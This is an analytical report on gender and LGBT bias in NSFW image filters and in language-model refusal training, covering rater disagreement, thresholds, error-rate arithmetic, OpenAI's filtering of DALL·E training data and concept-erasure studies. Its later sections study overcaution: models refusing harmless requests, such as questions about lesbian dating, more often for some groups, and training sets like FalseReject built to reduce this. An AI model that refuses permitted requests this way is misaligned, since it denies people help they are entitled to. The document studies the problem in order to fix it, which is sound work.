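Even with a fixed definition, labelers disagree. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people in the United States and Britain rated how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated pictures, each shown with its prompt. They formed 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. In the resulting dataset, DIVE, each picture has ratings from 20 to 30 of these groups. The pictures include 300 that the researchers classified as sexually explicit, from prompts such as "woman in maid outfit" and "lesbians at the club".

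Agreement among raters was low, with a reliability score of 0.24, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, women rated the pictures 1.08 on average and men 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters 0.77. These averages cover violent and stereotyped pictures as well as explicit ones.

The differences between individuals were much larger than those between groups. The probability that a randomly chosen woman rated a picture as more harmful than a randomly chosen man did was about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the pictures, the probability fell to 0.52.

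Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels to see how much the choice of raters would change the final labels. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and looked for pictures that only one panel would call unsafe. Panels of women flagged between 9 and 14 pictures of each kind (explicit, violent or biased) that panels of men would have passed. That is at most 5% of the 300 explicit pictures. South Asian panels also flagged several explicit pictures that the other panels passed.

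DIVE exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary pictures, because the researchers deliberately chose disputed ones. Trained raters had already judged a larger collection, and the pictures they disagreed on most made up about 17% of that collection but 53% of DIVE.

The trained raters and two image guard models, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, often disagreed on this difficult material too. All three judged 115 of the explicit pictures safe and 51 unsafe, but they disagreed on the other 134 (45%). Two developers would get quite different training labels if each relied on a different one of the three.

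These results do not show that raters cause the gap against women, because the study does not report whether raters are stricter about pictures of women than about comparable pictures of men. A rater who is stricter about all pictures raises the false-positive rate for both groups, but may raise it more for women if more of their pictures are borderline.

The women in DIVE were stricter raters than the men, which complicates the idea that male labelers are to blame. Hiring more women as raters could therefore increase the number of flags, though it might not, since a woman who finds a picture demeaning may rate it as harmful without thinking it is sexually explicit. Riccio and colleagues also mention the view that a lack of diversity among researchers and developers worsens the bias, and diversity may well help in writing definitions.

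Disagreement among raters matters most for material about the groups that filters tend to flag. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of how people in different regions rate offensive text, found more disagreement about items that mention social groups than about randomly selected items, with average standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.41. The study concerned offensive rather than sexual content, but it suggests that labels for sentences about lesbians, for example, depend more than usual on whom the developer hires to label them.

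The rule for combining ratings can turn a minority opinion into a label. Suppose 20% of people would call a certain picture racy. If three of them rate it and the majority decides, the picture has about a 10% chance of being labeled racy. If one vote is enough, the chance is 49%. A developer who wants to miss as few racy pictures as possible might choose the second rule, and the classifier would learn the standard of the strictest raters.

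Some developers use machines as labelers. NudeNet's makers first trained it on 160,000 pictures labeled by Yahoo's NSFW classifier. The stock-image company Freepik trained the detector used in *Bias at the End of the Score* on 100,000 synthetically labeled images. A biased labeling model could pass its errors on to the model it helps train, but this is not inevitable. On the WikiArt nudes, NudeNet was far less strict than OpenNSFW2, which comes from Yahoo's model, but it showed a bias against women that OpenNSFW2 did not. NudeNet's later training on other data seems to have changed both its strictness and its bias.

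### Thresholds set to miss little

Operators usually have stronger reasons to avoid misses than false positives. A missed picture may be child abuse material or an intimate photo posted without consent, while a false positive usually means somebody loses a harmless post. Meta says it removes sexual imagery by default to keep non-consensual and underage content from spreading. If an operator considers a miss nine times as bad as a false positive, it should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule, even though most items close to that threshold will be harmless.

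Vendors also advertise how much their filters catch. AWS promotes its service as "automatically flagging up to 95% of unsafe content", but that figure doesn't measure how many harmless pictures it flags. Cloudinary, an image-hosting company that offers Amazon's filter, uses a default threshold of 0.5, which customers can change for each category. One of its examples sets a threshold of 0.85 for women's swimwear and underwear, which would prevent many harmless pictures of women from being flagged.

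When one group's harmless pictures get higher scores than another's, a low threshold usually flags more of that group's pictures. It doesn't create a gap if the scores are the same. Suppose the scores of harmless pictures follow a bell curve, and women's pictures score half a standard deviation higher than men's. With a threshold two standard deviations above the men's average, the filter flags 2.3% of the men's pictures and 6.7% of the women's. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises the rates to 15.9% and 30.9%. The difference grows from about 4 percentage points to 15, even though the ratio falls.

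The evidence for this cause is mostly arithmetic. Documentation shows which thresholds vendors suggest, but not which ones their customers use.

### Why equal precision produces unequal false-positive rates

Error rates can also differ between two groups when a filter's flags are equally reliable for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why using COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, and that if the ratings are equally accurate but the groups reoffend at different rates, some difference in their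 error rates is unavoidable.

The argument applies to any system that sorts items into two classes. Suppose a group posts N items, and let p be the base rate, the share that are sexual. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of sexual items that the filter catches, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is another name for precision. The formula follows in four steps:

1. The group posts p × N sexual items, and the filter catches TPR × p × N of them.
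2. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so the total number of flags is TPR × p × N ÷ PPV.
3. The rest of the flags are wrong. Their number is TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
4. The false-positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of harmless items, (1 − p) × N.

N cancels out, which leaves

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

If the filter has the same precision and catches the same share of sexual items in both groups, only the first factor differs between them, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. The table shows an invented case in which the filter catches 90% of sexual items and has 80% precision for both groups.

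| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Items posted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sexual items | 1,000 | 200 |
| Sexual items caught | 900 | 180 |
| All flags | 1,125 | 225 |
| Wrong flags | 225 | 45 |
| Harmless items | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 0.46% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a harmless item from the first group is more than five times as likely to be flagged. If the filter instead wrongly flagged 2.5% of the second group's harmless items and still caught 90% of the sexual ones, it would make 245 wrong flags and 180 correct ones, and its precision for that group would fall to 42%. When base rates differ, an operator cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates unless the filter makes no false positives.

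Setting a different threshold for each group can equalize false-positive rates, but it has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold of 0.5, their false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 raises its rate to 26.9%. This removes the gap, but it wrongly flags almost three times as many harmless cases in that group and reduces precision from 68.5% to about 54%. Raising the first group's threshold instead would remove the gap without new false positives, but the filter would miss more cases it should flag. Either way, the operator would have to know which group each person belongs to.

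The false-positive rate matters most to someone whose harmless picture may be flagged, because it gives the chance of that happening. Precision matters more to a moderator deciding whether to trust a flag.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false-positive rates are a poor measure of unfairness because they also depend on the mix of cases in each group. Its examples concern pretrial detention, but the argument also applies to content filters. If women posted thousands of extra landscape pictures, none of which a filter would flag, their false-positive rate would fall, even though their swimsuit pictures would be as likely to be flagged as before. An operator could also equalize the rates by making the filter less accurate for one group, without helping either group.

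This is a good reason to compare similar pictures, such as swimwear with swimwear, as well as overall rates. But base rates can't explain why Microsoft's tool gave very different scores to women and men in underwear, and they can't easily explain the largest gap that Leu and colleagues measured. If precision and the share of sexual pictures caught were the same for both genders, that gap, a ratio of 28, would require the odds that a picture is sexual to be 28 times as high for women. If 1% of men's pictures were sexual, about 22% of women's would have to be.

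Once a developer has fixed a classifier and its threshold, adding sexual pictures to a group changes the precision but not the false-positive rate, so the formula doesn't mean that sexual pictures cause errors on harmless ones. The base rate affects the false-positive rate during training. In the invented training set at the start of this section, two thirds of the women's pictures and a quarter of the men's were sexual, so higher scores for women accurately reflected that data. If a company then uses the classifier on family photos or sports pictures, where the difference may be much smaller, the higher scores are wrong.

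### Whether the filter or the rule is at fault

Suppose a woman and a man post similar topless beach pictures, and a filter removes only hers because the platform bans female nipples. Researchers can disagree about whether to call this a filter error.

Those who blame the rule can point out that an error rate needs a fixed standard. If every auditor uses their own preferred rule, nobody can compare two filters or tell whether one has improved. Blaming the filter may also keep the rule from being examined. Meta admitted that removing the transgender and nonbinary couple's posts was a mistake, but the Oversight Board still found, as the Miami Herald reported, that the case revealed "fundamental issues with Meta's policies".

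The opposing argument is that measuring errors only against the rule can hide any amount of discrimination. A filter that perfectly enforced a ban on all pictures of women would have a false-positive rate of zero. The woman on the beach did the same thing as the man, but only her picture was removed. She is complaining about that unequal treatment, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure. The Sun Malaysia quotes the board saying that Meta's policy creates "greater barriers to expression for women, trans and gender non-binary people".

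In practice, errors caused by a rule are also hard to separate from errors caused by the filter, because anyone who writes a gendered rule can foresee mistakes about transgender and nonbinary people. The Drum (2023) interpreted the board's decision to mean that neither AI nor human reviewers could make the necessary distinctions at the scale Meta needs.

Rejecting the gendered rule doesn't settle how to count the errors, because a neutral rule could either allow or ban bare chests. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 topless beach pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and flags all the pictures of women and none of the men. If the rule allows bare chests, the filter is too strict toward women, with a false-positive rate of 100% for women and 0% for men. If the rule bans them, the filter has no false positives but is too lenient toward men, because it missed every picture of a man.

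An auditor can avoid that choice by reporting both the false-positive rate under the platform's actual rule and the share of matched pictures of women and men that the filter flags. If the false-positive rate differs between women and men, the filter is at fault, at least where the rule is clear enough to apply. If only the share flagged differs, the platform has to defend its rule.

Whether a block by a vendor's filter counts as a false positive depends on the customer's policy. Amazon's "Explicit" category includes exposed female nipples, so it suits a platform that bans them. If a platform allows everyone to go topless but uses the category unchanged, every image it blocks for showing female nipples is a false positive under the platform's rules, even though the classifier applied Amazon's definition correctly.

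## What filtering does to image generators

An image generator trained on filtered data learns only from the pictures that remain. If the filter removed more pictures of women than of men, the generator trains on fewer pictures of women and may produce fewer.

In 2022 OpenAI described an experiment on this effect from its development of DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

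### Two generators, one with filtered data

OpenAI wanted to remove violent and sexual pictures before training its image generator. It defined each category, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained classifiers on them. People then labeled more pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. To find false positives, OpenAI set the threshold low enough for a classifier to catch nearly everything it should, and people checked the pictures it flagged. To find misses, OpenAI searched for pictures similar to those the classifier had already missed.

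For the final run, OpenAI again chose a threshold that would miss very few images that violated its policy, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledges that most of the removed images didn't violate the policy.

The company then trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. As intended, the filtered version produced less explicit and violent material. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only men, while the unfiltered version had produced more men than women.

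OpenAI measured the effect on the data by counting certain words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

Since the two generators differed only in their training data, comparing them gives better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of finished products. The caption counts alone don't explain the CEO result, though. Suppose women appeared in 20% of the pictures of CEOs. If the filters removed 14% of the pictures of female CEOs and 6% of the pictures of male CEOs, women would still make up almost 19% of what was left. The filters may have removed businesswomen at a much higher rate than other women, or the generator may have exaggerated a small change in its data. The company doesn't report how many pictures it generated, so it may also have looked at too few to tell.

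The counts also combine the filters for sex and violence. Violent pictures probably show men more often, so the gap from the sexual filter alone may have been wider than 14% against 6%.

OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in more sexualized contexts, which would make some of the extra removals correct. It also suggested that the classifiers may have been biased despite its efforts to prevent that, which would make the extra removals false positives. Most of all the removed pictures were harmless, so many removals must have been mistakes, but OpenAI didn't publish separate false-positive rates for pictures of women and men.

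### Weighting the pictures that remain

OpenAI made some of the remaining pictures count for more during training, rather than putting back the harmless ones the filter had removed. It explains the idea with a dataset of cats and dogs in equal numbers, from which a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Cats now make up two thirds of the pictures, so a generator would draw too many of them. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance.

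In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which kinds of pictures a filter has thinned out. The company therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the full and the filtered dataset, and had it estimate which of the two a picture came from. Each picture's weight is

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The formula gives the following weights for the cats and dogs.

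| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the full dataset | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the filtered dataset | 67% | 33% |
| P(unfiltered), given the picture | 43% | 60% |
| P(filtered), given the picture | 57% | 40% |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A dog counts twice as much as a cat, as it should.

The new classifier has to be fairly weak. A very powerful one could learn the filter's exact rule. Since every remaining picture passed that rule, they would all get the same weight and nothing would change. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognize broad kinds of pictures but not predict the filter's decision on each one.

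The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1% each. Most of the other words the company checked also moved closer to their original frequencies. After the company trained the filtered version of GLIDE further with these weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered version on the prompts that had revealed the bias.

This repair aims only to make the filtered generator no more biased than the unfiltered one. The unfiltered GLIDE was already biased toward male CEOs, and weighting leaves that bias in place. Weighting also can't restore the pictures a filter removes. If a filter removes nearly every picture of a woman in a swimsuit, giving other pictures of women more weight can return the word "woman" to its old frequency, but the generator will still have been trained on very few pictures of women swimming.

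### Looser filters and a new output classifier

For the next version, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). This left more training data and was meant to reduce the bias against generating women, who were overrepresented among the pictures the sexual filter removed. The card doesn't report how much the bias fell. In an early trial, the generator's pictures of people tended to show young white women, but we can't attribute that to the looser filters without comparing it with a version trained on strictly filtered data.

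The early version also produced suggestive pictures that nobody had asked for. For example, a prompt describing "an individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park" could lead to one. The problem affected pictures of both sexes but was most noticeable for women. OpenAI therefore built a classifier to check every finished picture for racy content. It has much the same design as the CLIP-classifier that Leu and colleagues audited.

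The classifier needed pictures labeled as racy or not racy. At first, OpenAI ran users' prompts through a text moderation service and labeled a picture unsafe if its prompt was flagged. This produced many wrong labels, because a flagged prompt can still lead to a harmless picture. Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI scored them with Microsoft's image service. It didn't trust that service's yes-or-no labels, so it ranked the pictures by score, checked 1,024 of them by hand to find a good cutoff, and relabeled the rest accordingly.

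| Version of the classifier | Racy pictures caught, main test | FPR, main test | Racy pictures caught, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% |
| Better training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 83.0% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's scores | 87.4% | 9.6% | 89.8% |
| Final version | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% |

Cleaning the labels cut the false-positive rate from 16.9% to 9.6% and hardly changed the share of racy pictures caught in the main test.

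But Microsoft's service had rated women in underwear as far racier than men in The Guardian's test, published eight months earlier. If it overrates harmless pictures of women, more of them will score above the cutoff and be labeled "racy", and the new classifier may learn the same mistake. The manual check wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a cutoff that works well on average can still be wrong more often for women.

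The average false-positive rate can fall while the gap between women and men grows. Suppose half the harmless test pictures show women and half show men, with false-positive rates of 18.9% and 14.9%, for an average of 16.9%. If cleaning the labels lowered the rates to 16% and 3.2%, the average would fall to 9.6%, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would rise from 1.3 to 5.

These group rates are invented because OpenAI published none. The system card describes how a generator's filter could have inherited another company's bias, but it doesn't prove that this happened. The earlier labels depended on the wording of prompts and may have been more biased than Microsoft's scores. If so, the cleaning would have narrowed the gap.

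A bias in this classifier would also have affected the pictures users received. When the classifier flagged a picture, the system used it to steer a new one away from anything likely to be flagged again, so a user with a harmless prompt might get a different picture instead of a block. If the classifier wrongly flagged pictures of women more often, the system would have replaced more of them, and users would have had no way of knowing.

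### Removing a concept from a finished model

Developers who don't want to retrain a generator can try to remove a concept from it, a technique called concept erasure. Some methods adjust the parts of the model that connect words to pictures, so that a word such as "nudity" produces an unrelated image. Others fine-tune the model until it stops producing the unwanted content.

*Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning*, a paper on removing NSFW content from image generators, found that some methods can amplify a model's existing biases. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, provide figures for five methods. They generated pictures from neutral prompts such as "a person" and from matching prompts about a man and a woman. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were:

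gender score = average of (similarity of neutral to male picture − similarity of neutral to female picture)

A positive score means the generator's representation of "a person" is closer to its representation of a man than of a woman. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.005. Removing NSFW concepts raised the score with all four methods tested on that model, which seems to show that removing sexual content makes a generator's default person more male.

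The same methods had a similar effect when they removed things that have nothing to do with sex.

| Concepts removed | CA | ESD | UCE | MACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Everyday objects | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Celebrities | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Art styles | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
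| Company logos | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

On average, removing logos shifted the score slightly more than removing NSFW material did, so the shift looks like a side effect of editing the model at all, not a result of removing sexualized pictures of women. The fifth method, FMN, moved the score in the other direction. When Wei and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score fell from 0.009 to −0.002 after NSFW removal, and by the same amount after logo removal.

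The changes are also small, and the researchers give no margins of error. Their NSFW category covers seven concepts, including hate and self-harm, so removing only sexual content could have a different effect.

Wei and colleagues also measured something closer to a false positive by asking the edited models for harmless subjects that look similar to NSFW ones. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the requested subject 63% of the time. After NSFW removal, the rate fell to between 48% and 62%, depending on the method. With FMN, it fell from 73% to 24%. Concept removal can therefore damage a model's ability to draw harmless things, much as an overly strict filter blocks them. The researchers didn't compare this damage for pictures of women and men, but could do so by asking for harmless swimmers or dancers of each gender.

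### Current practice in open datasets

Developers of open datasets still prefer strict filters. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 103.8 million captioned pictures for training image generators. They ran three NSFW detectors on the candidate pictures and removed any that at least one detector flagged, accepting some false positives to miss fewer NSFW pictures. This removed 1.19 million pictures, about 1% of the pool.

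One of the three was Bumble's Private Detector, which had flagged female nudes in art more often than male ones. Aubin and colleagues found that the pictures just above its threshold were mostly mild or even safe, and that the nudity in them was typically in sculptures and paintings. They also found that another detector, Falcon, rejected many pictures that were not clearly unsafe.

Because one flag is enough to remove a picture, a biased detector's mistakes count even when the other two detectors flag nothing. Suppose one detector wrongly flags 2% of the harmless pictures of women and 1% of those of men, the other two each wrongly flag 1% of both, and no harmless picture gets more than one flag. The dataset then loses 4% of the harmless pictures of women and 3% of those of men. Requiring two flags would keep them all, but would also let more sexual pictures through.

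In a sample of about 5 million pictures from the filtered dataset, labeled by a vision-language model, women and men were roughly balanced. This doesn't show that the filters were fair, because they could have removed more pictures of women from a pool that began with more of them.

A rough calculation suggests filtering couldn't have changed the overall balance of women and men much. By one of the researchers' estimates, people make up 22.5% of the content, or about 23 million pictures. Even if every picture the NSFW detectors removed showed a woman, women's share would have fallen only from about 52% to 50%. The effect on particular kinds of pictures, such as those of women at the beach or in paintings, could be far larger.

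Before running the NSFW detectors, Aubin and colleagues discarded pictures from the two largest sources that were too small or had a low score for visual appeal, which left about 91 million out of 2.8 billion. If the scoring model gives higher scores to pictures of one gender, this step could have changed the gender balance far more than the detectors did.

Other generators made about 13% of the pictures in the dataset. Those generators had their own training data, and the researchers ran the generated pictures through the same NSFW detectors as the rest. A gap that one developer's filters create can therefore spread to generators that other developers train later.

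Outsiders could measure at least part of the filters' effect, because two of the three detectors and the source collections are public. They could rerun those two detectors on a sample, label the people in the rejected pictures, and count the mistaken rejections for each gender.

### When the detector is also the measuring instrument

Studies that use an NSFW detector to count a generator's sexual pictures also count the detector's mistakes. If s is the share of pictures that really are sexual, then

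share flagged = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

Suppose 5% of a generator's pictures of women and 5% of its pictures of men are sexual, and a detector catches 90% of the sexual pictures in each group. If the detector's false-positive rate is 6% for women and 1% for men, it will flag 10.2% of the pictures of women and 5.5% of the pictures of men. The generator will seem to sexualize women almost twice as often as men, even though the true rate is the same.

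Researchers can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

s = (share flagged − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the women's pictures, this gives (10.2% − 6%) ÷ (90% − 6%) = 5%, the true share. The correction requires the detector's error rates for each group on that generator's pictures, which means labeling a sample by hand. Error rates from ordinary photographs may not apply to generated pictures.

The same problem can make a safety measure look better than it is. OpenAI reports that after it added the steering step to DALL·E 3, only 0.7% of difficult test prompts still produced unwanted racy pictures. The company generally used output classifiers for such evaluations. If it used the same classifier to steer the generator and grade the results, the 0.7% partly measures how well the generator avoids that classifier's flags. It would leave out racy pictures that the classifier tended to miss.

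*Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, published in January 2026, shows how hard such results are to interpret. The researchers generated 26,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts that combined a trait, a race and a gender, such as "happy", "Black" and "woman". Their NSFW detector flagged the pictures of women more often than those of men. They also noticed that the women's necks, shoulders and cleavage were more often bare. That observation doesn't depend on the detector, but they made it by eye and didn't count. The detector may have been reacting to a real difference in clothing and still have been wrong to flag the pictures, since bare shoulders are harmless under most rules.

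Human ratings avoid the detector's bias. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people rate 1,200 generated pictures from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (NSFW), with three ratings per picture. The prompts described women, men and non-binary people in positive, neutral or negative terms. According to the paper's text, pictures of women from neutral prompts, such as "a woman with narrow lips", had especially low NSFW ratings. These were about half a point below the ratings for women from negative prompts and 0.6 points below those for men from positive prompts.

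This seems to contradict the detector's results, but the differences may run in the opposite direction. The researchers used a statistics program that normally subtracts the first group in each comparison from the second. If their table keeps that order, women from neutral prompts had the higher ratings. That reading would also reverse a finding the researchers describe as contrary to expectations, that positive prompts about women led to uglier pictures.

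Even with the direction settled, neither study would directly test the other's findings, because Dinkar and colleagues used different generators and asked for full-length photos instead of front photos. In a proper test, people would rate the same pictures that the detector scored.

Human ratings aren't neutral either. The raters were all women, mostly in their twenties and early thirties and living in Britain, and they saw the prompt along with each picture. They agreed moderately well on what was NSFW. If they considered bare shoulders more sexual on a woman than on a man, their ratings would be biased in the same way as a detector's.

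One of the two generators in this study, Freepik's F-Lite, was trained only on pictures labeled safe for work. Dinkar and colleagues found no significant difference between its ratings and those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Across both generators, about 22% of the ratings were in the upper half of the scale, although none of the prompts tried to get around safety measures. The comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering, because the generators differ in other ways and the developers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 also used NSFW classifiers on their data. But it shows that a developer can filter out pictures labeled unsafe, with whatever false positives that involves, and still produce a generator that sexualizes people when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

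## How refusal training can inherit or correct a filter's errors

A model inherits a filter's mistakes only if the developer uses the filter, or something that behaves like it, in refusal training. Developers write a policy, collect and label prompts, produce the answers they want, and fine-tune the model on those answers. Most then use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unequal errors can enter at any of these steps, and a later step can remove some of them.

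### What the policy leaves open

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The February 2025 version, as quoted by the news site Slashdot, barred erotica but made exceptions for science, history, news, creative work and other contexts "where sensitive content is appropriate". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes its content rules as three tiers. The strictest covers only sexual content involving minors, which a model may not produce even by reworking text the user supplies. Erotica is in the most lenient tier, which lets a model rework text the user supplies.

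Unlike Meta's rule on nipples, the quoted rule doesn't mention gender, but labelers could still apply it unequally. For example, they could call a kiss between two women erotica more readily than a kiss between a woman and a man.

The strictest rule could also affect groups unequally. People call adult women "girls" more often than they call adult men "boys", so a model that refuses whenever age is in doubt will probably decline more harmless requests about women than about men. The ban on "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) could have a similar effect, because a question about how to report an assault shares many words with a request for forbidden material.

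A developer can reduce these problems by including matched examples in the policy, such as one love scene repeated with different couples and given the same verdict each time. The examples also need to specify the user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, so declining a romantic scene may be correct for a teenager but an over-refusal for an adult.

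### Which prompts the model practices on

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training OpenAI used for GPT-5. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as "Erotic" or "Privacy", with its own written policy. If a classifier does the sorting, it might put a harmless question about lesbian dating under "Erotic" and leave the same question about a straight couple out of the safety data. The model could still learn to answer the question about lesbian dating, but it would learn to treat it as sensitive.

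A training set can teach a false cue even when every label is correct. If most of a classifier's training pictures of women are sexual, it may learn to treat the presence of a woman as a sign of sexual content. Similarly, if nearly all the training prompts that mention transgender women ask for pornography, the model may also refuse harmless prompts that mention them, unless the developer adds harmless examples with ordinary answers.

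In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) searched three public datasets that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer. Terms such as "transgender" and "non binary" turned up 1,043 examples in SHP, which comes from Reddit, 250 in HH-RLHF and 12 in OASST. Some examples contained insults or sexual material to demonstrate a refusal. The paper doesn't report how many, so we can't tell whether refusals dominate what these datasets teach about transgender people.

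### When a filter supplies the labels

The cheapest way to label thousands of prompts is to run a filter on them and label the ones it flags "refuse". In the invented example below, the filter catches 90% of forbidden prompts about each group, but its false-positive rate is 6% for group A and 2% for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Forbidden prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
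| Correct "refuse" labels | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong "refuse" labels | 600 | 200 |
| All "refuse" labels | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Share of "refuse" labels that are wrong | 40% | 18% |

The effect of the wrong labels depends on which prompts have them. If they are scattered at random, 6% of harmless prompts of any given kind about group A are labeled "refuse" and the rest are labeled "comply". A model that always gives the more common answer will comply with all of them, correcting the filter's errors. A model that reproduces the proportions in its data will refuse 6% of harmless prompts about A and 2% of those about B, as the filter does. Fine-tuning pushes a model toward reproducing the proportions, but developers can set it to give its most likely answer, so its actual behavior may fall somewhere in between.

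Now suppose the errors cluster around dating. Each group has 700 harmless prompts about dating, and the filter flags 560 of those about A but 70 of those about B. Its other 40 errors for A and 130 for B are scattered among the remaining prompts. Because 80% of the dating prompts about A are now labeled "refuse", a model that gives the more common label for each kind of prompt will refuse all 700 dating prompts about A and no other harmless prompts. Its false-positive rate is 7% for A and zero for B, a wider gap than the filter's.

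The model can refuse one group's dating prompts and comply with another's only because it can tell the groups apart. If it ignored which group a prompt mentioned, it would learn from all 1,400 dating prompts together, and because only 45% of them are labeled "refuse", it would comply with them all. Random errors cancel out because nothing in the prompt predicts them, but when errors are more common for one group, a word like "lesbian" can predict them.

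Real filters' errors probably cluster, since a word list makes the same mistake every time a listed word appears.

### What human relabeling would change

People could check the filter's flags before training. In the example, they would read the 2,600 flagged prompts instead of all 22,000. If they made no mistakes, they would remove all 800 wrong "refuse" labels, but the 200 forbidden prompts that the filter missed would still be labeled "comply".

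Imperfect reviewers can help more than their error rate suggests. If they correct 80% of the wrong labels in both groups, 120 remain for A and 40 for B, so A's rate of wrong labels is still three times B's. But if the corrections are spread evenly, only 112 of the 700 dating prompts about A (16%) still have a "refuse" label, so a model that gives the more common answer will now comply with all 700.

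This works only if the reviewers don't share the filter's bias. If they correct just 30% of the wrong labels on dating prompts about A, 392 of the 700 prompts (56%) keep the "refuse" label, and the model still refuses all 700. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers reproduced their annotators' stereotypes, so reviewers could realistically share the filter's bias.

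A developer can test reviewers by swapping the group mentioned in some prompts and checking whether the verdict changes. A more thorough method is to include both versions of each prompt in the training data with the same label, so that the group no longer predicts whether the model should refuse. Someone still has to check the swapped prompts, because changing the group sometimes changes the meaning.

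### Answers written with the policy in view

OpenAI's method for GPT-5 uses a policy to produce the desired answer, without needing a filter's yes-or-no label. In the fine-tuning stage that Yuan and colleagues describe, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the prompt, the policy for the prompt's category, and an instruction to consult that policy. OpenAI records the model's reasoning and answer, then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model on what remains. The new model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it.

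OpenAI used this approach, called deliberative alignment, for its earlier models o1 and o3, which learned either to comply or to refuse. GPT-5 learned to answer fully, give a limited answer that stays within the policy, or decline with a short reason and an alternative.

A reasoning model that is given the policy could correct a filter's errors, for example by treating a question about lesbian dating as allowed, but it could also introduce its own bias. A second model checks the answers against the policy, and OpenAI discards unsafe ones. A check for safety alone would not remove needless refusals, because they are safe.

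### Training sets that teach models to refuse less

Developers can also fine-tune a model on harmless prompts that it is likely to refuse. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of about 15,000 such prompts with answers, plus 1,100 for testing, covering 44 topics. The topics include advice on adult content, the generation of sexually explicit content, and sexual crimes.

Zhang and colleagues used one language model to write harmless prompts that looked unsafe and another to check whether they were harmless. The first model then used that feedback to make its next attempt look more dangerous. They kept a prompt only if at least one of four other models refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. For the test set, people also checked that each prompt had a safe answer.

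The researchers trained five small models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from the new set. Adding the new examples raised the share of new test prompts that received at least a partial answer from 57–70% to 96–99%. The models' handling of harmful prompts hardly changed.

The improvement was smaller on OR-Bench, an older benchmark of the same kind, where the share rose from 45% to 65% for Llama-3 8B and from 53% to 77% for Qwen-2.5 7B. OR-Bench is not a fully independent test, because Zhang and colleagues used it as one of their sources when generating prompts.

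The scores also count a partial answer as a success. The training answers distinguish safe from unsafe readings of the question and end with a caution. If a model answered a question about a straight couple plainly but added warnings when the same question was about a lesbian couple, both answers would therefore count as successful.

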